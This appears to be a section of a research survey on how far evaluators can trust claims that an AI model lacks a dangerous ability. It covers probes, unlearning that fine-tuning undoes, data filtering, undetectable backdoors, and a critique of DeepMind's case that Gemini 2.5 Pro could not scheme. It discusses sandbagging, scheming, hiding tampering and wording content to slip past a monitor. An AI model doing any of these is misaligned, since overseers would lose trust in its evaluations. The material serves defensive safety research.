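The team studied Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used about 1,700 questions on four kinds of fact that are hard to guess, such as who somebody married or which label released a record. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer if it had not come up. They then scored every answer with both external methods and an internal one. The external methods used only the probabilities the model gives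 to words, including the probability of "True" when it is asked whether an answer is correct. The internal method was a linear probe on the model's activations, trained on about 2,000 other questions so that it could not have learned the tested answers.

The probe found more knowledge than any external method in all three models, by 40% on average in relative terms. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so evaluators cannot correct for hidden knowledge by adding a standard margin to a model's test score.

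In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in those samples. An evaluator who saw 1,000 failures could correctly conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate for this way of asking was below 0.3%, but not that the information was absent from the weights. Some of the 9% may be luck, especially where the model gave only a few different wrong answers, since the correct one is then more likely to rank first by chance.

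The danger of misuse depends on whether anybody can turn this kind of knowledge into an answer. The probe identified the right answer after Gekhman and colleagues had supplied it. If a question has only a few possible answers, an attacker could have the probe score each one, but this won't work for a weapon design because nobody can list all the candidates. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest, from those the model did produce, improved accuracy by 12% in relative terms. Gekhman and colleagues estimate that another 40% was out of reach only because the model never produced the right answers.

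Probes, like ordinary tests, give only a lower bound on what a model knows, because they can miss knowledge that is there. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, note that linear probes can recover information from activations but are not powerful enough to detect everything stored in the weights. In their example, probes do poorly on a model treated with RMU, a method for suppressing hazardous knowledge, but attackers can still extract the knowledge with the right prompts. Probes also need labelled examples. Gekhman and colleagues could make theirs because every question had one known answer, but nobody can label examples of an ability that has never been seen.

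#### Hidden knowledge is not sandbagging

The gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured in Llama, Mistral and Gemma seems to be an ordinary result of how language models generate text, since these models had no apparent reason to conceal who had married whom. A gap in a new model therefore does not prove that the model is deliberately withholding answers. To show that, researchers would need evidence of the mechanism that suppresses the answers.

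Sharkey and colleagues describe the discovery that chat models share a single direction in their activations that helps cause them to refuse harmful requests. Other researchers then searched for prompts that suppressed this direction, which may be a more efficient way to get past refusals than searching with the whole model. This internal evidence gave evaluators a better elicitation method, but it did not put an upper bound on the model's ability.

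Deliberate underperformance might leave no such simple trace. In the auditing game, deception probes responded to Cedar, which held back on many tests, but failed on Oak, which held back on one. The arithmetic for training also applies to probes. If a probe caught half of all sandbagging models and never raised a false alarm, a negative result would double the odds that a model is honest. For both probes and training, the catch rate is unknown for a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

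### Unlearning, and how the knowledge comes back

Developers can also try to make a model unable by removing knowledge after training, which is called unlearning. If it worked as the name suggests, the developer could claim that the knowledge was gone from the weights. Deeb and Roger set out what that would mean. Suppose the fact to remove is the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. If the right answer had been 1949 instead, a truly cleaned model should have come out no predictably different. In symbols, if $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning process, then

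$$I\big(U(\theta); Y\big) = 0$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much the cleaned weights reveal about the answer.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger tested it with an attack. They applied unlearning to sets of facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century. Then they retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Learning the date of one event doesn't help the model work out the date of another, so if its score on the remaining facts went up, the retraining must have elicited facts that were still in the weights rather than taught them.

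Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and tried three unlearning methods: RMU, training the model away from the right answers, and training it on wrong ones. They tuned each so that performance on other subjects fell by no more than 5%. For every method, retraining on 628 facts brought back at least 88% of the original accuracy on the other facts. That ratio slightly overstates the recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60% on questions with four options, a model that had completely forgotten would still score 25%, or 42% of the original. Recovering 88% would then mean recovering about 79% of the accuracy above chance, so most of the knowledge was still there by either measure.

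The team also planted facts in a model by fine-tuning and then tried to unlearn them. These facts were harder to recover than facts learned in pretraining, so experiments that use planted facts may make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

Later work has mostly agreed. The methods that Che and colleagues tested in 2025 were undone within 16 steps of fine-tuning unless they had also damaged the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods, quickly stopped working even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopaedia text unrelated to biology, so an attacker would not need any dangerous data. This is probably because training after the fact mostly changes how a model reaches its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. An unlearned model's low score on a quiz about hazardous knowledge is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge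 is missing.

### Never teaching it in the first place

A developer who filters the training data doesn't have to remove knowledge from the model later. Sandbagging also doesn't undermine an argument based on filtering, because a model cannot withhold facts it never learned.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They had a language model list technical terms from about 24,000 papers on hazardous biology. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training set. A weaker filter, which they used only for the last stage of training, sent such documents to a small classifier and kept those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training, and the team saw no loss in the models' general abilities.

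The team measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. The questions are easy to game, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a harder version in which the model scores each answer without seeing the others. On this version the filtered models did no better than chance.

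The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning throughout, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards that developers add after training. Fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text, which had undone circuit breaking, didn't raise the filtered models' scores.

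The attack budget was small in some respects. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more. They expect good data to be the real obstacle, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost over 200,000 dollars to make. But the filter ran on a public collection of web text, so an attacker could run a similar one and keep what it rejects. If the rejected documents were of average length, they would total about 42 billion tokens, roughly 140 times as many as the attack used. Much of that would be harmless biology, but some would presumably be what the filter was meant to catch.

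The fine-tuning results are themselves a failed attempt at elicitation, and O'Brien and colleagues note that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst a model can do. One attack, which altered the models' activations directly, did surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but not on the harder version, perhaps because it taught the models to guess better. Filtered models' scores also often went up when the team trained them on deliberately false biology, probably for a similar reason, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows more biology.

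The models were also small, and weaker than others of their size. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. But in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models spanning about two orders of magnitude in size and reported that filtering became more effective as the models grew. The strength of the claim also depends on the filter. More than 90% of the documents passed on the keyword check alone, so a hazardous document that used other words would have entered the training data. Outsiders usually can't check any of this. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data by mid-2025, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they tested the result.

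### From missing knowledge to a missing skill

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the filtered models could use the missing facts when given them. They had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous biology papers, each easy to answer with the abstract and hard without it. When the abstract was in the prompt, the filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read a technical passage and use it.

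Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from answering even when they were given the abstract. But every combination of defences failed when the team both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract. Anyone who bases an inability claim on filtering therefore has to exclude attackers who can get the relevant documents, or show that the documents alone are not enough.

That exclusion is reasonable for some tasks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper with a search tool could read it without the model, so the model adds little. This holds best when the hard part is finding the fact. A model that can combine thirty papers into a working procedure may add a great deal, even if a person could have found every one of them, and filtering does not affect that ability.

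Filtering training data also seems to work better against some dangers than others. Earlier studies that filtered out toxic text instead of technical knowledge found that the resulting models were sometimes less robust against attacks than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as being rude or complying with harmful requests. Skills like hacking probably fall in between. A developer can remove write-ups of particular attacks, but models learn to read code and find its mistakes from ordinary programming text, and without that text they would not be useful for programming.

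## What can be proved about a model's limits

A developer who carefully filters the training data still can't be certain what the model is unable to do. A mathematical proof could offer that certainty if its assumptions fit the real model. Researchers have proved that some behaviour can go undetected by any practical test, and that a model's size or design limits how much it can compute or store.

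### Behaviour that tests rarely meet

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that gives the same answers as a safe model except on certain inputs, called triggers. Triggers are rare in testing but common in use, and they can arise without anyone planting them. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested on data with hardly any snow and then driven in a snowy region.

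Suppose one test input in 100,000 is a trigger and the evaluators run 10,000 tests. The chance that they meet at least one trigger is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.095$$

so about nine times in ten they see only safe answers. For a 95% chance of meeting a trigger, they would need about 300,000 tests. As with sixty failed attempts in a row, clean results do limit how common the behaviour can be among the test inputs. That limit doesn't carry over to real use, where the mix of inputs is different.

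Srivastava turns this into a theorem about estimating harm. Let $p_{\text{test}}$ and $p_{\text{use}}$ be the shares of triggers in testing and in use, and let $L$ be the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The evaluators draw $m$ random test inputs and estimate the average harm in use without knowing whether the model is the safe one or the unsafe one. Whatever method they use, their expected error in the worse of the two cases is at least

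$$\frac{p_{\text{use}}\,L}{4}\,(1-p_{\text{test}})^m$$

If half the inputs in deployment are triggers and only triggers cause harm, with $L = 1$, the average harm is 0 for the safe model and 0.5 for the unsafe one. After 10,000 tests, the formula gives an error of at least 0.11. The actual error is about twice as large, because evaluators who have seen no trigger can do little better than guess 0.25, which is off by 0.25 for either model.

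Skilled evaluators don't draw inputs at random but choose each one in the light of earlier answers. Srivastava's bound for them relies on scattering the triggers randomly over all possible inputs, so that no strategy can improve on a chance of $p_{\text{test}}$ per attempt. The error is then at least

$$\frac{p_{\text{test}}\,L}{4}\,(1-m\,p_{\text{test}})$$

which in the same example is about two in a million. This is a much weaker result, because scattering the triggers makes them as rare in use as in testing. Evaluators who simply declared the model safe would be wrong about the average harm by one part in 100,000. That could still matter for a harm that must not happen even once, but the theorem does not show that clever testing would miss a common danger.

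### Behaviour that nobody can find

Triggers can be common in use and still escape clever testing only if someone knows something the evaluators don't. In Srivastava's construction, some people have the secret key to a trapdoor one-way function $f$, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without the key. Each input has two parts, $x$ and $y$, and the model misbehaves only if $f(y) = x$. People with the key can find a matching $y$ for any $x$, so they can make every input a trigger. Evaluators without the key have to guess. If each part is 128 bits long, a guess has one chance in about $3 \times 10^{38}$ of being a trigger, so no realistic amount of testing would find one.

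The proof assumes that such functions exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the evaluators can't compute $f$ themselves. Otherwise they could pick any $y$, work out $x$ and send the pair. But the model has to compute $f$ to recognise its triggers, so evaluators who have the weights might find $f$ in them.

Srivastava also proves a more hopeful result about evaluators who can use a probe on the model's activations. They need a probe that beats chance, a model whose hidden state has only two values, and a sample of inputs from real use. Let $\gamma$ be the share of triggers the probe catches plus the share of other inputs it correctly clears, minus 1. To estimate the harm to within $t$, with a chance $\eta$ of missing by more, it is enough to collect

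$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2 t^2}\,\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

inputs from use and as many from testing. With a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, a tolerance of five points and 95% confidence, that is about 62,000 of each.

The sample from real use matters more here than the probe. Evaluators who can score the model's answers to such a sample could average the scores instead, and about 740 inputs would give the same accuracy. The proof, in a single-author preprint, still contains abandoned steps from an earlier version, and the preprint's formula for correcting the probe's errors fails when triggers are rare. If 1% of inputs are triggers and only triggers do harm, the formula with the same probe gives about 9% of a trigger's true harm.

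Access to the weights may not be enough either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to plant a backdoor in any classifier so that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. A dishonest company could, for example, train a loan classifier for a bank and sell applicants a way to get any loan approved by changing a few digits. For certain simple training methods, no efficient procedure can tell the backdoored model from an honest one, even with all the weights and training data. In those cases, the company follows the normal method and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. These results also depend on cryptographic assumptions.

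Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that the more general kind of backdoor can survive further training, so nobody can count on fine-tuning to remove hidden behaviour planted by a determined saboteur. But all these proofs concern what somebody could build. Srivastava points out that they do not imply that ordinary training produces such models, and the strongest backdoor result covers simple classifiers, not language models. The proofs matter most to a buyer who didn't see the training. A developer that trained the model itself, using random numbers it trusts, has much less reason to worry about this kind of sabotage.

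### What a model can compute in one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which send their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. The number of layers stays the same however long the input is, and this limits what the model can work out before it writes anything. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, review the proofs, which compare transformers with circuits made of simple logic gates:

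1. Take a transformer with a fixed number of layers, whose numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length.
2. A small circuit of fixed depth can reproduce each operation in a layer. The averaging in attention requires majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1.
3. Joining these circuits together gives one circuit for the whole transformer, still of fixed depth.
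4. In one pass, the transformer can therefore solve only problems in the class that such circuits can solve, known as TC⁰.

This is an upper bound, but it is hard to say which problems it excludes, because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input length. *A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models* (2024) lists evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving equations as out of reach in one pass if TC⁰ differs from a related class, which is also unproved. If the precision is fixed, as it is in real hardware, the transformer loses the equivalent of majority gates. It then follows, without any unproved assumption, that no such model can determine, for inputs of every length, whether most of the bits are ones.

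Writing out intermediate steps lifts the limit, because each new token gives the model another pass with its earlier work in view. The exact results depend on the type of attention, but the pattern is this:

| Steps written for an input of length $n$ | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $n$ | Only problems solvable in time of order $n^2$ |
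| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything that a computer can compute |

The proofs for the last two rows have the transformer imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes down every move, adds up the moves to find the current position on the tape, and looks up what it last wrote there. This shows that suitable weights exist, but *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) cautions that training may not find them. The upper bounds hold however the model is trained, because they apply to all possible weights.

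A further problem is that the theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. One of them guarantees that a transformer fails a task of $L$ dependent steps in a single pass if

$$H \cdot d \cdot p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads, $d$ is how many numbers represent each token, and $p$ is the precision in bits. For a small model with 12 heads, 768 numbers per token and 16-bit precision, even $L = 1$ requires an input of more than $10^{82}$ tokens, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) accordingly treats this bound as a reason to expect difficulty with step-by-step problems and not as a prediction.

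Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculate limits for real models at practical lengths. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something people can interpret, such as written reasoning. They published a program that finds an upper bound on this depth for any neural network. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports a bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, an open model from Google, on inputs of 256,000 tokens. DiffusionGemma, which refines its text over many rounds, has a bound of 23,571 if people can interpret what passes from one round to the next, and 608,016 if they can't.

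These bounds apply to full-sized models, and because they come from the network's design, neither prompting nor ordinary fine-tuning should raise them. They support the argument that a model has to do any chain of reasoning longer than the bound in text that a monitor can read. To show from these bounds that a model can't do a dangerous task, someone would have to prove that the task takes more than 21,235 sequential steps and that the model couldn't write any of them down. Nobody has done this for any dangerous task.

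### How much the weights can hold

A model can also store only a limited amount of information from its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this limit by training small transformers, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on random sequences. Random data contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 704 bits. As the team added sequences, the total each model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

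At that rate, a model with a million parameters holds 3.6 million bits, or about 0.45 megabytes, enough for roughly 5,100 of the sequences. A model with a trillion parameters, 50,000 times larger than any in the experiment, would hold about 450 gigabytes if the rate stayed the same. The rate may change, because it depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the 3.6-bit figure with an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter, based on invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for another family of small transformers.

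Morris and colleagues call their measurement of 3.6 bits per parameter a lower bound on capacity, because training may not find the weights that store the most, so it can't be used as an upper bound. The proved upper bound is the information in the weights. For 16-bit weights that is 16 bits per parameter, or 2 megabytes for the small model and 2 terabytes for the large one.

A model cannot memorize more random data than its weights can store. A million-parameter model with 16-bit weights stores at most 16 million bits, so it cannot reproduce from memory a whole list of 200,000 random 128-bit keys, which contains 25.6 million bits. This holds for any prompt and any amount of training, because every model of that size has the same limit.

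Dangerous knowledge is seldom like a list of random keys. A 300-page manual takes up about 600 kilobytes as plain text, and a trillion-parameter model could hold 750,000 such manuals even at 3.6 bits per parameter. A skill may need less space. A model that has learned to add can answer sums it never saw in training, so a limit on how many facts it can memorise does not usefully limit the answers it can work out.

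### Proofs about a particular model

The bounds on computation and storage cover every model of a certain design or size. Evaluators can also prove how well a particular model performs by running it on every possible input, if there are few enough. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for shorter proofs that use an understanding of how the model works. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and 8,320 parameters, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models did this by attending much more strongly to larger numbers and copying the number they attended to.

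Each proof consists of a calculation on the weights and a theorem that its result never exceeds the model's true accuracy. The results, averaged over the 151 models, were these:

| Method of proof | Operations needed | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
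| Also use the explanation of how attention works | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee gets weaker because a proof has to cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the model's matrices separately, the errors were small, but their worst possible combination was large enough to make the guarantee worthless. They suspect that larger networks will have the same problem, because there may be no short explanation of why small errors don't build up from layer to layer.

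The proofs establish a minimum accuracy for the models, but a claim that a model can't do something needs a maximum. The method allows any scoring rule, so an evaluator could score failures instead, and a guaranteed minimum failure rate gives a maximum success rate. But the guarantee is an average over a stated set of inputs, while an attacker looks for the best one. A proof that a model fails on 99.9999% of 16.8 million inputs would still allow 16 successes.

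Later work has extended the method only slightly. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proved guarantees for many, but not all, of a set of small networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining two elements, like adding hours on a clock. Researchers had to write such proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a way to generate them from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but describes several layers at once. The main test model, TinyStories-Instruct-33M, writes simple stories and has 33 million parameters, about 30,000 times fewer than a trillion-parameter model. The errors were too large for any useful guarantee about the whole model, although the bounds within single layers were meaningful.

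### Why no theorem covers a cyberattack

A theorem can cover a task that has an exact definition, such as finding the largest of four numbers. Helping with a cyberattack has no exact definition, because success depends on the target's software, its defenders and what the attacker already knows. An evaluator could precisely define a narrower task, such as producing an input that overflows one particular buffer, but a proof that a model can't do that wouldn't show that it can't exploit other weaknesses.

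A proof would also have to cover the whole system that the attacker uses. The limits on a single pass don't apply to a model that writes notes, and the limits on storage don't apply to facts in a document that the model can open. Inside Naptime, for example, GPT-4 Turbo could run long calculations in a Python interpreter. A theorem would still have to bound the model's skill at choosing the next step, but nobody has defined that skill mathematically or proved how much of it an attack requires.

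## How strong an inability claim the evidence supports in a safety case

Since no theorem covers a cyberattack, a developer who claims that a model can't help with one has to argue from tests. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote out the form that such an argument can take in a safety case. With the safety margin as a step of its own, it runs like this:

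1. Threat model: the developer lists the ways in which somebody could use the model to do unacceptable harm.
2. Proxy tasks: if somebody could do that harm with the model, the model would also score above a certain threshold on a set of safe tasks.
3. Elicitation: the evaluators got the model to perform as well as the attacker could.
4. Margin: the threshold is low enough to allow for whatever the evaluators missed.
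5. Conclusion: the model scored below the threshold, so it does not pose an unacceptable risk of this kind.

Each entry in the threat model combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and the developer claims that the model does not make that person as capable as a cybersecurity apprentice. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest scenarios, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that the same tasks are hard for models and people. A model might fail at something an apprentice can do and still search a million lines of code better than any expert.

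Developers also can't list attacks that nobody has thought of. For these, the template relies on the developer to watch for new kinds of attack after release, revise the safety case and take the model offline in an emergency. That part of the safety case is not a claim of inability, and it doesn't work once the weights are public. Goemans and colleagues add that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

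The template's proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, some for finding weaknesses and others for exploiting them. To set the threshold, evaluators need to know how well people at each skill level would do with only internet search. This method can go wrong if commercial pressure leads evaluators to pick tasks that the model does badly, or if the people in the experiment are less motivated than real attackers.

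The effort evaluators must make depends on the attacker. For a sophisticated one, Goemans and colleagues want them to add tools, build scaffolds and fine-tune the model until further work brings little improvement. Even then, other groups may keep better methods secret, and a state may have a private database of software vulnerabilities to train the model on. The template addresses both problems with a conservative threshold, but it doesn't specify how conservative.

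In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues sketch a possible margin that covers a year of expected gains from better prompts and scaffolds, plus further training with over 10% of the compute used in pretraining. Once actual progress has used up the margin, the developer has to write a new safety case.

Earlier examples suggest how large a margin has to be. A better scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified by about 1.2 in log-odds. If a 50% success rate on some task were dangerous, a margin of that size would put the threshold at 23%. If we treat GPT-4 Turbo's scores as success rates, a margin as large as its gain from Naptime would put the threshold below 1%, which many harmless models would also exceed.

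Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to rely on inability arguments, because developers already test for dangerous abilities and the methods are fairly well established. They don't expect this to last, because models will eventually cross the thresholds for those abilities if they keep improving. Developers will then have to argue that safeguards prevent harm, that the model can be trusted not to cause it, or that other AI systems have verified that it won't.

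### Whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme

An inability argument can also cover a model that acts on its own. In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside the company by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The argument avoids the harder problem of showing that the model's aims are good. In April 2026, six outside reviewers published a critique after about four person-months of work. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out the argument like this:

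1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own situation and the ability to act on it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. So it could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

If $H$ stands for severe harm, $S$ for stealth and $A$ for awareness, the logic is

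$$H \Rightarrow (S \wedge A), \qquad \neg S \vee \neg A, \qquad \text{so } \neg H$$

DeepMind based the premise about stealth on a comparison with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. Its evidence that Gemini lacks these abilities came from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test the model had to tamper with something and then hide the evidence, and in another it had to word forbidden content so that a monitor would miss it. Gemini did badly on both. Most of the awareness tests checked whether a model would notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, and current models did not do this reliably.

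#### Failing on purpose

According to Barrett and colleagues, DeepMind took no steps to rule out sandbagging, so its results are only lower bounds on the model's capabilities. A model with the awareness that the tests are meant to detect would be able to fail them deliberately and would have a reason to do so. This objection to the form of the argument is sound, but how much it matters for Gemini 2.5 Pro depends on how likely a 2025 model was to fail deliberately across a set of tests. Goemans and colleagues had thought 2024 models very unlikely to be capable of such deception.

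DeepMind could have fine-tuned the model on the tests before scoring it, and a low score after that would have been much stronger evidence.

#### Three tests rather than eleven

Nine of the eleven awareness tasks use the same idea about the configuration file, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. Suppose a model with basic situational awareness would fail any one distinct test half the time. It would fail all of eleven independent tests once in 2,048 tries, but it would fail all of three once in eight.

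The reviewers consider only two of the five stealth tests useful evidence for DeepMind. In a test of sabotaging decisions, current models swayed people 35% to 56% of the time without being detected, which counts slightly against the inability claim.

The tests also covered only the language model itself, mostly in single sessions. A deployed system has memory, tools and instructions, which may give the model information it couldn't work out for itself. The reviewers conclude that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini performs poorly on these tests, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment. This seems right even if sandbagging is not a concern.

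#### One failure in a billion

Barrett and colleagues also point out that safety engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that can cause severe harm, and that no known method can do this through black-box testing alone. Even if no attempt failed, it would take about three billion attempts, or 95 years at one attempt per second, to establish a 95% upper limit of one in a billion on the failure probability.

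This objection applies to every behavioural test of every large model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, give one reason why older industries are better placed: engineers design an aircraft system to a specification and can analyse its parts, whereas developers discover what an AI model can do only after training it. The objection rules out relying on inability alone, but an inability claim doesn't have to reach one in a billion by itself if the safety case has other support, such as evidence that the model is not misaligned.

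#### Harm without stealth

The reviewers cite accidents as evidence against the premise that harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over 460 million dollars. Both accidents happened without anyone hiding anything, and required only access to a powerful system and a failure of the usual checks.

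The Knight Capital example does not meet the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which starts at a billion dollars or 100 deaths. The CrowdStrike example does, since the reviewers put losses at two billion dollars or more in Britain alone. That outage was an accident, not scheming, but a model that wanted to cause one like it would need to get only one bad change past a reviewer, which takes much less skill than deceiving a company for months. This is the most damaging objection because it would hold even if DeepMind's tests were perfect.

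#### What DeepMind had already conceded

Phuong clarified the main claim for the reviewers before they started, and DeepMind could comment on a draft. DeepMind's paper anticipated much of the criticism. It listed sandbagging, later improvements in scaffolds, tests that might be too specific, and human comparison scores from very few people. It also noted that a model could act faster than its overseers or get more chances to do harm than an employee. DeepMind considered these weaknesses important but expected the case to hold for the near future, and limited it to immediate successors within four months.

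That is a reasonable position for research about a 2025 model. The reviewers judged the paper as they would judge support for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. They also called it unusually explicit about its structure and said its gaps reflected the state of the field. The evidence supports "probably not" for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not the "almost certainly incapable" in the paper's abstract or the even stronger "could not" in its diagram.

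### Combining several lines of evidence

DeepMind's argument needs only one of two abilities to be missing, so it can survive an error in one set of tests. But sandbagging could make both sets fail at once. The same problem arises whenever a developer combines evidence.

Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. The developer trains the model on the task and tests it. The test misses the ability in 10% of the models that have it, and correctly clears 95% of the models that don't. If the test clears this model, the chance that it has the ability anyway is

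$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.02}{0.78} \approx 2.6\%$$

The developer then adds an extrapolation from smaller models. On its own, this wrongly clears 30% of the models that have the ability and correctly clears 90% of those that don't. If its mistakes are independent of the trained test's mistakes, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.95 \times 0.9} \approx 0.9\%$$

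Now suppose the developer fine-tuned the smaller models on the same demonstrations as the large one. If those demonstrations are poor, both methods will underestimate the ability. The extrapolation still misses 30% of capable models overall, but it misses 80% of the ones the trained test missed. Replacing 0.3 with 0.8 in the formula gives the last row of the table.

| Evidence | Chance that the model has the ability |
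|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Trained test clears it | 2.6% |
| Extrapolation also clears it, with independent mistakes | 0.9% |
| Extrapolation also clears it, with a shared cause of mistakes | 2.3% |

More evidence of the same kind would not help much. Let $\pi$ be the developer's initial estimate, and let $c$ be the share of capable models that would defeat every method, for example because nobody knows how to demonstrate the skill. However many methods clear the model, the chance that it has the ability is at least

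$$\frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi)}$$

Suppose the prior probability that a model has a capability, $\pi$, is 20%, and the chance that a test would miss the capability every time for the same reason, $c$, is 5%. Repeating the test then cannot lower the probability that the model has the capability below about 1.2%. A developer gains more by looking for a method that fails for different reasons, such as checking a record of what was in the training data, than by repeating a good test.

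The answer also depends heavily on numbers that developers have to guess. An initial estimate of 50% instead of 20% would raise the result from 2.6% to 9.5%. The 10% miss rate is also optimistic for a model that sandbags for its own reasons. The two successes out of two in the auditing game are compatible with a miss rate as high as 78%, and at that rate a clean test only lowers the chance from 20% to 17%.

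Even if the chance that the model has the ability is only 2.6%, the safety case still needs strong support from other arguments. Buhl and colleagues' example of an acceptable risk is a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. To meet that threshold, a model with the ability would need to have less than about a one in 250,000 chance per year of causing such an event. The safety case would have to establish this through safeguards or evidence about the model's aims.

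### A lone user, a state and the model itself

The same test supports claims of very different strength, depending on whose efforts the claim covers. The next table applies the formula to three claims. Every input except the 78% is invented, and the test again clears 95% of the models that lack the ability.

| Whose efforts the claim covers | Chance of the ability before testing | Chance that the test misses it | Chance after a clean test |
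|---|---|---|---|
| A lone user with a small budget and no access to the weights | 10% | 5% | 0.6% |
| A state that has the weights | 40% | 40% | 22% |
| The model acting on its own | 20% | 10% to 78% | 2.6% to 17% |

A safety case can make a strong claim about what a lone user could not get a model to do, because such a user is unlikely to find a hidden ability that a professional team could not bring out even with fine-tuning.

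If the adversary is a state, the evaluators lose this advantage, so both the initial chance and the miss rate in the table are higher. A claim of inability is then credible only if the model falls far short of the threshold even after the best fine-tuning the developer can manage. For a model near the threshold, the developer needs a different argument, such as that the weights are well protected.

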